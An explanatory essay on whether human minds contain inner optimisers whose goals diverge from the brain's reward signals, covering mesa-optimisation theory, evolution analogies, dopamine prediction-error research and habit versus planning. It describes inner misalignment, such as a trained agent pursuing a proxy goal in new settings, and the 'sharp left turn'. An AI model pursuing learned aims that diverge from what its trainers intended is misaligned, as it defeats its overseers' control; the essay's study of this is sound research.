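# Do human minds contain inner optimisers that diverge from the brain's reward signals?

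## The question and where it came from

The human brain learns partly from reward. When something turns out better than a person expected, a small group of cells releases dopamine, a chemical that changes the connections between other cells, and the person becomes more likely to act the same way again. Over years, this learning helps produce an adult who makes plans, compares them and pursues goals that may be decades away. If reward learning creates a second optimiser in the brain, a process with its own objective, that objective could easily differ from what the reward signals favour. In 2020 Adam Scholl asked on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, why, in that case, people do not regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the two.

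Scholl was discussing a paper in which neuroscientists at the AI company DeepMind proposed that dopamine trains the front part of the brain into a learning system in its own right. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, worry about a similar scenario, in which training produces a capable system whose aims differ from the ones the training rewarded. If the worry is sound and the proposal is right, every human childhood carries the same risk, yet most people grow up to hold jobs and feed their children. Perhaps the theory overstates the danger, perhaps brains have some protection that machines lack, or perhaps conflicts between learned aims and reward are common and go by other names.

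### Optimisers that produce optimisers

An optimiser is a process that selects among options according to how well they serve some objective. For example, a chess program can score the available moves and play the best one. The vocabulary for one optimiser producing another comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses a narrower definition. Under that definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies and scores them against an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The optimiser is the person who looked through possible tools and chose the cap. Researchers disagree about whether anything in a brain meets this definition.

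In machine learning, the learning algorithm is an optimiser in this sense. It adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network, keeping the changes that improve the network's score on some task. The resulting network is usually like the bottle cap, good at something without searching for anything. But a network could also come to run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the plan whose outcome it scores highest. The learning algorithm is then the outer optimiser, and the network is the inner one. Hubinger and colleagues call them the base optimiser and the mesa-optimiser, where "mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below".

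Programmers choose the outer objective. Nobody chooses the inner one, which is simply whatever objective happened to produce good performance during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The training rewards it according to

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

An agent that cared only about colour would be following a different rule:

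O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In the training mazes, the two rules always give the same score, so the rewards cannot favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may be incompetent and fail to get anywhere. The troubling possibility is that it skilfully steers to the red objects in maze after maze. Inner misalignment is this difference between the objective an inner optimiser pursues and the objective it was trained on. It is distinct from outer misalignment, where the programmers wrote a reward that failed to capture what they wanted.

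In this framework, the mesa-optimiser is the network as a whole, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a subagent that emerges inside the network. When we apply Scholl's puzzle to brains, the same reasoning suggests that a second optimiser could be the person's ordinary planning rather than a small rival within them. A conflict with the reward signals might then involve no feeling of inner struggle. Someone could pursue a goal wholeheartedly, and the mismatch would show only when that goal was compared with the rewards through which they learned it.

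The other detail is that brains keep learning. In the standard machine case, training stops, and from then on the network's behaviour depends on its own objective and no longer on the outer one. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, stresses this difference in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In human learning, he writes, the outer algorithm edits the inner one every second, and without those edits the inner one would be like an amnesiac, unable to keep track even of a conversation. He adds that the split into outer and inner is not very helpful for such a system. That is a fair warning, but Scholl's question remains open. A maze agent that kept learning would find that red objects no longer brought reward, and its preference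 for red might fade. Finding out how far human goals fade in the same way requires studying people.

### Evolution and dopamine as separate outer optimisers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Scholl that humanity is itself a failure of inner alignment. Natural selection shaped humans according to inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an individual's genes spread through its own children and through relatives it helps, but hardly anyone has that as a goal. Scholl answered that he was asking about the gap between dopamine and what it trains within a brain, not the gap between evolution and brains in Yudkowsky's example.

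The two cases share a shape, which makes them easy to confuse.

| | Evolution, over many generations | Reward learning, within one life |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimiser | Natural selection | The brain's reward learning |
| What it changes | The genome, and through it the brain's learning rules and innate rewards | Connections in one brain |
| What it favours | Genes that leave more copies than their rivals | Behaviour that brings more reward |
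| Possible inner optimiser | The brain | The person's learned planning and goals |
| Time for one step | A generation | A second or less |
| Correction during a person's life | None | Continual |

Byrnes illustrates the separation by comparing a person with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the program's code, evolution to the engineers who wrote it, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained player. In those terms, Yudkowsky's example is about whether the engineers got what they wanted, and Scholl was asking whether the trained player is trying to score points.

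Yudkowsky's side of this has long been disputed. The usual evidence for misalignment is contraception. Hubinger and colleagues mention the more general decision not to have children, but they offer evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) draws the opposite lesson. It scores the species rather than the individual, puts human success at more than ten thousand times that of a typical great ape species, and points out that archaeologists have found no ruins left by clever animals that became too intelligent to reproduce. Commenters objected that natural selection does not favour large populations. One of them, TekhneMakre, described a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly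 less. Such a gene spreads until every member carries it, even if the species then dies out. Cannell replied that groups and species compete as well. His critics seem to be right about what selection mostly does, but whether humans count as misaligned depends on the objective chosen. Contraception hardly matters if the objective is headcount, but it is a clear loss for many of the people who use it if the objective is the relative frequency of their genes.

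Others deny that the comparison teaches much about training. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that people learn from reward signals and prediction errors all their lives. (The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun whatever kept its aims in line.) On this view, an ancient forager and a modern office worker are two separate training runs of the same kind of system in different surroundings, rather than one system trained on the savannah and then released into cities. Pope estimates that, even at only two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years that evolution needs for one. Evolution also can't correct a person while they are learning something bad for fitness, so a wide gap between fitness and what people want is to be expected. Pope had already argued, in *Evolution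 is a bad analogy for AGI*, that human learning and reward circuitry are a better guide to how inner values arise, but later called being more informative than evolution a very low bar. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a loose analogy and replaces it with a fable. A demigod named Ev designs humans for genetic fitness. She can't make them want fitness as such, so she gives them innate drives, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that grows with hunger. When she returns after 100,000 years, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the appetite she gave them.

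Ev's surprise leaves Scholl's question open, because a person's goals can differ from her purpose in two ways. The innate rewards may be a poor stand-in for fitness, and the goals a person learns may depart from the innate rewards. Contraception mostly illustrates the first. A couple who use it do worse by evolution's measure, but sex still gives them the touch and pleasure that the brain treats as good without having to learn it. Ice cream is similar, because its sugar triggers an innate reward that reinforces eating it. Neither case requires a learned goal that departs from reward. Such a goal could also exist in someone who succeeds by evolution's measure. A father who goes short of food and sleep for years so that six children can eat does well by his genes, but his goal may or may not still follow the rewards that first taught it to him. Yudkowsky's example does show that an optimiser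 can build another optimiser with different aims, but in that example the outer process never corrects the inner one during its life, whereas dopamine constantly corrects people.

### The parts of the brain involved

In Byrnes's account, one subsystem of the brain learns a model of the world and takes foresighted actions that tend to bring reward, while a separate subsystem works out what the reward is. The brain's anatomy does not divide this neatly, but the account gives a rough idea of where an inner optimiser and the reward signal would have to be.

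- The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain's folded outer layer, holds goals, plans and recent events in mind, which makes it the main candidate for an inner optimiser.
- The striatum, a structure deep beneath the cortex, receives signals from most of the cortex and helps to determine which of several possible actions goes ahead.
- The midbrain dopamine neurons, a small population of cells near the centre of the brain, send dopamine to both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex and so carry much of the signal from which those regions learn.
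- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors and regulates bodily needs such as food, water and warmth, and it helps to make a meal worth more to a hungry person than to a full one.
- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and includes the midbrain at its upper end, relays early signals of taste and pain and runs many reactions that nobody has to learn.

### What an answer has to establish

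To claim that human minds contain misaligned inner optimisers, one must first specify the reward signal well enough to tell what it rewards. Otherwise, any behaviour can be described as either matching the signal or diverging from it. The signal could be sugar on the tongue, a burst of dopamine or a feeling of satisfaction, and a person's goals might match one of these but not another.

Answering yes requires an inner optimiser as well as a divergence from reward. Reward shapes many human behaviours that involve no search. Someone who reaches for a light switch where it used to be, a week after an electrician moved it, is following an old habit. The habit no longer leads to the reward that shaped it, but it has no objective of its own, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for a way to do so. To count as an inner optimiser, a learned process has to select among options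 according to how well they serve some end.

There must also be a real difference in goals, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective an optimiser uses from the one an observer would infer by watching it. In the red-door mazes, an observer could watch all of training without learning which objective the agent had. Goals are even harder to infer in people, because someone who seems to sacrifice reward may be mistaken about the facts, or may be getting another reward that the observer overlooked, such as company or approval. The informative cases are those where a person knows that a goal no longer brings what it once did, expects no other reward, and still pursues it competently.

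Finally, the question needs a measure of severity, because Scholl asked about catastrophe, not just difference. The measure could be the reward a person forgoes, the damage to their health and livelihood, or their own later judgement of what happened. The dispute over whether evolution succeeded shows how much the answer depends on the measure chosen. These measures can give very different results for the same person. A monk who fasts and stays celibate for forty years gives up a great deal of primary reward, but he may be in good health at the end and may regret none of it.

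## What the brain's reward signal is

Whether a person's goal diverges from the brain's reward signal depends on what counts as reward. A woman training for a marathon on a cold, wet morning has sore legs and isn't enjoying herself, but her brain has learned to value training runs because earlier races brought her praise and company. If reward means warmth, freedom from pain, or pleasure in the moment, she is giving it up. If it means the value her brain has learned to place on running, she is following it closely. If it means a burst of dopamine, she may get none during the run, because many dopamine neurons respond mainly to surprises and the run is as unpleasant as she expected.

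The brain's "reward signal" could refer to any of four things. Primary reward is an outcome that the brain treats as good or bad without having learned to, such as sugar, warmth or pain. Learned value is the brain's estimate of how much reward a situation, action or thought leads to. The reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things turn out than that estimate, and most neuroscientists think dopamine carries it. Felt pleasure is the experience of enjoying something. Experimenters can separate these four, though everyday speech uses one word for all of them.

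### The prediction error

The standard theory takes its formula from temporal difference learning, a method that computer scientists developed for training machines:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation at one moment and s′ the situation at the next. The primary reward that arrives in between is r, while V(s) and V(s′) are the learned values of the two situations. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The error δ is therefore the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before. The learner then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate, α:

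new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly shows a monkey a light and then gives it juice with a reward value of 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 1, so future rewards are not discounted. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the moments before it keep a value of 0, and no further reward follows the juice.

On the first trial, the light has a value of 0, so the error when it appears is 0. The monkey does not expect the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the light to 0.1. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.1 because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.1. The error at the juice is now 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the value of the light rises to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19.

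| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two errors add up to 1 on every trial, so learning moves the error from the juice to the light. If the experimenter withholds the juice on trial 51, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, and the light's value drops to about 0.90.

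Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. In one task, a monkey earned a drop of fruit juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey got no juice after a mistake, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light. This drop is hard to explain if dopamine simply registers pleasant events, because nothing happened at that moment except that the juice failed to come. Depending on the experiment, between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded to rewards in this way. Few responded to puffs of air on the hand or drops of salty water in the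 mouth.

The formula also explains a result psychologists call blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error left to learn from.

The prediction error, however, is better understood as the correction that the outer optimiser makes to the learner than as the thing the optimiser favours. Someone who eats a good dinner every night, exactly as expected, gets almost no error from the food, but it would be odd to conclude that the dinners had stopped being rewarding. The error's direction comes from r, the primary reward, which depends on the state of the body. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat their fill of one of two foods and then offered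 them a choice. Dopamine release fell for the food they had just filled up on, and the old pattern returned when the rats were hungry again.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued for decades that the popular view of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical confuses two processes. "Wanting" is the pull towards a reward, and "liking" is the pleasure of having it. He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks either process can occur without conscious feeling.

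Berridge and his colleagues measured "liking" in animals by watching their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. These rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar in their mouths. Mice with a mutation that raises dopamine ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs of liking when they tasted it. Opioid drugs in a small part of the nucleus accumbens, the region at the lower front of the striatum, did increase those signs.

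More recent work with a different method fits this division. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found that the dopamine pathways they studied in rats drove the search for reward triggered by a cue, but not collecting the reward.

The experiments are good evidence that the brain can make an animal pursue something without making it enjoy the result more, although a lip-lick is only indirect evidence of what a rat feels, if it feels anything. Addiction may be a human case. So a person who chases what she no longer enjoys may just have a strong "want" and a weak "like", rather than anything resembling an inner optimiser with its own objective.

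### The dispute over what dopamine signals

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenged the prediction-error account. It proposes that an animal searches its memory for what came before an important event, rather than constantly forecasting reward. On this account, a cue that precedes reward more often than chance would explain is probably a cause, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

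The two theories predict the same results for most older experiments, including the monkey recordings, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine carries prediction errors, the response should start high and then shrink a little as the mice learn that sugar comes often in this place. Instead, the response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed time to learn that sugar was good.

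Other tests used a sound that came three seconds before the sugar. When the experimenters lengthened the wait to nine seconds, the mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly, and dopamine did not dip at three seconds, when the sugar used to arrive. When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped their anticipatory licking, but the sound kept triggering dopamine well after that. In another test, two cues came before the reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrived. The standard theory predicted that the mice would fail to learn, but all of them learned.

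Applying the formula requires deciding how the animal divides time into situations, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every possible choice. Defenders of the standard theory emphasise this limitation. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay on a neuroscience news site by a researcher on the prediction-error side, argues that the eleven tests rule out only fairly simple versions, which earlier work had already shown to be inadequate. It also describes a 2020 experiment in which mice moved through a virtual world towards a reward. Dopamine briefly rose when the experimenters teleported a mouse closer to the reward and briefly fell when they teleported it further away. The formula predicts this, because V(s′) − V(s) is the change in value from one moment to the next. According to the essay, the causal model does not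 reproduce these results, although Jeong and colleagues had claimed that it did. The model also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when no reward follows a 90 per cent chance than when none follows a 10 per cent chance.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) gave the defenders more specific evidence. Mice learned that a cue predicted reward, and the experimenters then introduced extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue signalled the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both cases, so the causal account, in which the mouse looks back from each reward to what came before it, has trouble explaining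 the difference.

In February 2026, the laboratory of Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who also supervised the eleven tests, published another challenge, described in Neuroscience News' *Less Experience Leads to Faster Neural Adaptation*. The experiment found that how much the brain learns from a pairing of cue and reward depends on the time since the last one. *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) explains that total learning over a given period therefore depends on the timing of rewards, and adding more repetitions does not speed it up. The simple formula doesn't include this effect. In the juice example, each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap whether the trials are a minute or an hour apart. A defender could change the formula so that the learning rate varies with the time between trials.

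Other work from 2026 extends the theory. Dopamine often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which is puzzling if dopamine signals surprise. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a model that explains the climb by combining two kinds of learning. A preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026), proposes that dopamine bursts affect an animal's immediate behaviour as well as its learning.

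Specialists still disagree. Wolfram Schultz, who made the original recordings, told The Transmitter that the new studies add interesting aspects to the models. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton thinks the models need adjusting as a result, while Erin Calipari of Vanderbilt doubts that the theory explains behaviour well. The prediction-error account still seems more likely to be right for the nucleus accumbens, mainly because of the teleport results and the experiment with extra rewards, but the simple version in the juice example is almost certainly incomplete.

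The dispute has limited bearing on the question of human goals, because both theories begin with outcomes that matter to an animal innately and end with the animal valuing whatever leads to them. They differ more on what happens when the reward goes away. In the formula, a cue that no longer brings juice steadily loses its value, but in the mice, the dopamine response to the sound continued after both the sugar and the licking had stopped. If human brains do something similar, a goal that no longer brings reward could keep some of its pull for longer than the formula suggests.

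### Dopamine signals that ignore reward

Dopamine also signals different things in different parts of the striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. In the lower front of the striatum, dopamine followed reward in the familiar way. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mouse got used to making the movement after a particular sound, and grew again when the experimenters replaced the sound with unfamiliar white noise. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that dopamine in the tail carries an action prediction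 error, the gap between what the animal does and what it usually does in that situation.

They then tested whether the signal drives learning by using light to trigger dopamine in the tail as mice chose a particular side. The mice gradually came to favour that side over the session. The stimulation did not bias the individual choices during which it occurred, so the dopamine seems to have strengthened a habit without directly driving the choice. The mice also didn't prefer places where they received the stimulation, though they probably would have if it felt good.

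A system that only repeats past actions can't learn a task by itself. In a computer model, such a system kept choosing left and right at random because its past choices had been random. When paired with a second system that learned from reward, it sped up learning and gradually took over the choices. The mice showed a similar shift. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

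Repetition maintains a habit that reward started, so the behaviour can continue after the reward stops, even without an inner optimiser. For example, someone may keep reaching for a light switch's old position after an electrician has moved it.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues before the rats had any reason to connect the cues with reward. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models dopamine in the outer part of the striatum as a partial prediction error, which compares the outcome with what the stimulus alone predicted and leaves out the animal's other expectations. Treating dopamine as a single signal is therefore a simplification, and so is any objective inferred from that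 signal.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes calls the part of the brain that computes primary reward the steering subsystem, and the part that learns from it the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It follows evolved rules and sends the learning subsystem many other training signals besides reward. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the hippocampus (which is important for memory), the cerebellum and the striatum, and it has very little knowledge at birth. The magazine Asterisk published a detailed and sympathetic account of the idea.

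It is hard to explain how innate rules could respond to ideas that nobody is born with. A young scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels ashamed, but no gene can specify "admired scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. These predictions attach innate reactions to thoughts that the person acquired long after birth. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, which is close to learned value as defined above.

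Several findings fit this picture:

- A survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues in 2023 found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is where one would expect complexity if evolution had written detailed rules there and left the cortex to learn.
- Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals reunite.
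- Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it. Their dopamine neurons fire according to how close each note comes to the remembered one, and the error signals quieten when the bird sings to a mate.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send their signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

There is therefore good evidence that innate circuits set many of the rewards for a flexible learner, though this broad claim isn't unique to Byrnes. His sharp division between learning and steering regions is less certain, because the steering regions also change somewhat with experience. Thought Assessors remain a hypothesis. None of the findings above shows hundreds of separate predictors in a human brain, and the account in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

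The songbird also shows that a primary reward needn't be a substance or a sensation. An innate rule rewards the bird for matching a song it had to learn, even though it gets no food for a good note. If people have similar rules for company, play or the good opinion of others, then the marathon runner's praise is partly a primary reward, and her running on a cold morning diverges less from reward than it seemed to.

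### Whether the brain has an objective at all

One objection is that the brain has no single objective for a person to be misaligned with. A programmer who trains a maze agent can point to a line of code that defines the reward. The brain has hunger, thirst, pain, loneliness and many other signals, with no equivalent line that adds them up.

Alignment researchers discussing Byrnes's work have replied that an outer criterion doesn't have to be a single number. The brain reinforces some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, and a learned goal can diverge from that pattern however many dimensions the pattern has. Otherwise, engineers could solve inner misalignment just by scoring their systems on several scales, which is implausible. Schultz and colleagues had suggested in 1997 that one number would not be enough in realistic surroundings, because an animal that received only a general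 signal of "better than expected" might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

The reply seems right, but divergence is harder to identify when the reward signal has many dimensions. If someone gives up food for company, one innate reward has outweighed another, and a learned goal may not have diverged from either. Divergence is clear when a person gives up reward on some dimensions and gains none on the others.

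A deeper version of the objection is that brains did not evolve to maximise reward. Evolution kept whichever reward signals led to surviving offspring, given how animals responded to them. On this view, a reward circuit's function is to produce the behaviour it tends to produce, and calling a person misaligned for failing to maximise the circuit's output is like calling a thermostat faulty for not making the house as hot as possible.

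Defenders of the comparison answer that a machine trained by reward needn't be trying to maximise it either. They imagine two children with the same sugar circuit. One grows up with lollipops and the other with chocolate, and each comes to love the sweet they grew up with. The circuit has produced two different goals, so its objective can't be inferred from what a child ends up wanting. In their view, the only objective in the circuit itself is its own activation.

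Each side is partly right. "Misalignment" can describe a real gap between what the outer process reinforces and what the person goes on to pursue, and that gap is enough to raise Scholl's puzzle. But the word can't mean a malfunction here, because people have no obligation to maximise reward.

A definition of reward should leave open whether people's goals can diverge from it. Schultz (2006), in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, points out that rewards are defined mainly by their effects on behaviour, unlike light or sound, which can be defined by their physical properties. That works well in a laboratory, where an experimenter wants to know what a monkey will work for. But if reward is whatever people choose, then the runner in the rain, the miser and the hunger striker are all maximising it by definition. The suggestion that people always choose the thought that is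 most rewarding at that moment has the same problem, unless someone can measure the reward separately from the choice.

From here on, "reward" alone means primary reward, which depends on the state of the body at the time and includes any innate rewards people get from company, play and approval. A goal diverges from reward when a person pursues it even though another option that they know about and could take would bring more reward over time. Dopamine helps the brain learn from reward, and learned value is the brain's estimate of reward, which can be out of date or wrong. Pleasure is useful evidence that someone is getting a reward, but the rats without dopamine show that it can occur without the drive to pursue one.

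## What counts as an inner optimiser

A goal can diverge from reward only if something in the brain pursues it, and researchers disagree about which processes qualify. For example, a girl learning chess from her grandfather gets a biscuit whenever she wins, and among the beginners she plays, whoever captures more pieces usually wins. After a few months, she plays to capture pieces. If she looks through her possible moves and picks the one that takes the most valuable piece, she is running a search with a different objective from winning, which earned her the biscuits. If her hand goes to any piece she can take, she has a habit, though her grandfather might not be able to tell the difference by watching her play.

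### Search and control

Hubinger and colleagues would count only the girl who searches, because their definition requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. They also count people as optimisers. They say that plants follow rules natural selection picked in advance, whereas human brains also run goal-directed searches, which let people build computers, something entirely new to evolution.

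Critics of the definition argue that people would fail it, because the brain presumably has no part that stores an objective function the way a chess program stores a formula for scoring positions. Whether people meet the definition seems to depend on the timescale. Someone looking for the cheapest flight that arrives before noon can state her objective and check each flight against it, so for the few minutes she spends searching, her thinking comes close to the strict definition. But nobody has found a formula in the brain that ranks flights, friendships and careers on one scale.

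Hubinger and colleagues concede in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They also explain why some tasks don't require an optimiser. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training need not produce a search, but searching does seem to have helped humans survive on the savannah.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best, so only its final choice matters. A control process has a single attempt, so it has to correct its course along the way, as a heat-seeking missile does using its sensors.

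Hubinger and colleagues count selection, but not control, as optimisation. Demski doubts this choice because it excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent internal target. It may also exclude guided missiles, if they track their targets with a simple model of the world but steer by formula. A chess program is a controller during a real game because it can't take back a move, but it uses selection to examine many moves before playing one. Putting a search inside a controller is the best way Demski knows to make it powerful, although he thinks systems begin to resemble agents before that stage.

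Alignment researchers distinguish two kinds of inner optimiser that training can produce, mesa-search and mesa-control. People are certainly controllers, because they live each week only once and can't try several versions and keep the best. They also search some of the time, by imagining several plans for next week and choosing between them.

Researchers tend to worry less about mesa-control. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a later essay by Demski, explains that it is hard to see why a network would memorise highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. The essay answers that a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. That is true, but the reason for worrying less still matters for people. A habit that outlasts its reward can't invent a new method when the old one fails. If a person's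 goals ever diverge badly from reward, planning is probably what makes the divergence severe.

### Any process that learns

A broader usage covers learning processes that arise inside a trained system. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, uses "mesa-optimization" for a learned process that runs during a single pass of data through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The DeepMind network that prompted Scholl's question also qualifies under this usage, because it kept improving at new problems after its makers had frozen its connections.

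A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the 2020 discussion in which Scholl raised his puzzle, thought the result was close to no evidence that the network contained a search algorithm. The network faced problems like an unfamiliar row of slot machines, where the best approach is to try several machines and then stay with the one that pays most. Any well-trained player has to act on what it has already seen.

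A tourist who tries three cafés near her hotel and goes back to the best one has adapted in the same way. Her behaviour is not evidence that she has an objective that could conflict with the rewards that shaped her.

### The steered optimiser

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, proposes a different description for brains. He imagines an AI system with two layers, both written by programmers, and thinks the brain works in more or less the same way, with the genome in place of the programmers. The process runs as follows:

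1. The genome builds both layers, which correspond to the learning and steering subsystems: a learner that can already plan, and a second layer that calculates its rewards.
2. The learner forms concepts from experience. Its goals have to wait for these concepts. A programmer who wants a machine to make paperclips can't simply write that goal into a learner of this kind, because the code contains no concept of a paperclip until the machine has learned one.
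3. When a reward arrives, the learner works out what predicted it, adopts that as a goal and plans how to get more. In Byrnes's example, someone tries a new food, finds it delicious and starts going to a different grocery shop to buy it again.
4. The second layer continues to send rewards as the learner grows more capable. Nothing resets the learner, so a whole life is one long training episode.

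In the scenario that worried Hubinger and colleagues, training may or may not produce a planner inside the network, and the network is hard to understand throughout. A steered optimiser has a planner from the start. It begins simple and becomes harder to understand as it learns. It can still be misaligned, because the goals it forms may not match the formula that the second layer uses to calculate reward. Byrnes thinks the human brain fits both descriptions, because evolution searched over possible brains and arrived at a steered optimiser.

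Byrnes says he wants his definition of an optimiser to include humans, so he allows an optimiser to have inconsistent goals and to do some things for other reasons, as long as it sometimes uses foresight to pursue a goal. This is reasonable, but it means that calling people optimisers in his sense isn't a discovery about the brain.

If he is right, the girl's ability to compare chess moves came from machinery her genes built rather than from rewards, and the biscuits influenced what she used it for. The inner optimiser's knowledge and goals would then be learned, while its basic method of planning would be innate. Reward learning has a larger role in the DeepMind proposal, where it produces a second learning process.

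Scholl raised a different doubt about steering in the 2020 discussion, replying that reward may only ever check a small part of a person's thinking. Suppose a woman spends a year considering dozens of streets, recipes and loans for a bakery she wants to open, then acts on one plan. Her brain may attach a learned value to each idea as it occurs to her, but those values are only predictions. The smell of the first loaves and the length of the queue can correct her predictions about the plan she carried out, but they provide much less information about the plans she dropped.

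Byrnes makes the related point that a person has to actually take a drug, not just think about taking it, to acquire the goal of taking it again. He later added that the brain partly gets round this limit through another form of learning. Scholl's point therefore weakens the idea of constant correction without overturning it. Reward can correct a taste for a new food within minutes, but a retirement plan may go forty years without a direct test. Whether people receive enough correction to prevent disaster is a separate question.

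### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists can distinguish planning from habit without finding an objective in the brain. The classic test is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter pairs the pellets with a drug that makes the rat ill, until it no longer wants them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

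Withholding the pellets prevents the rat from learning during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. If it presses as much as before, it is acting out of habit. In the prediction-error formula, pressing still has a high learned value because no error has occurred to lower it.

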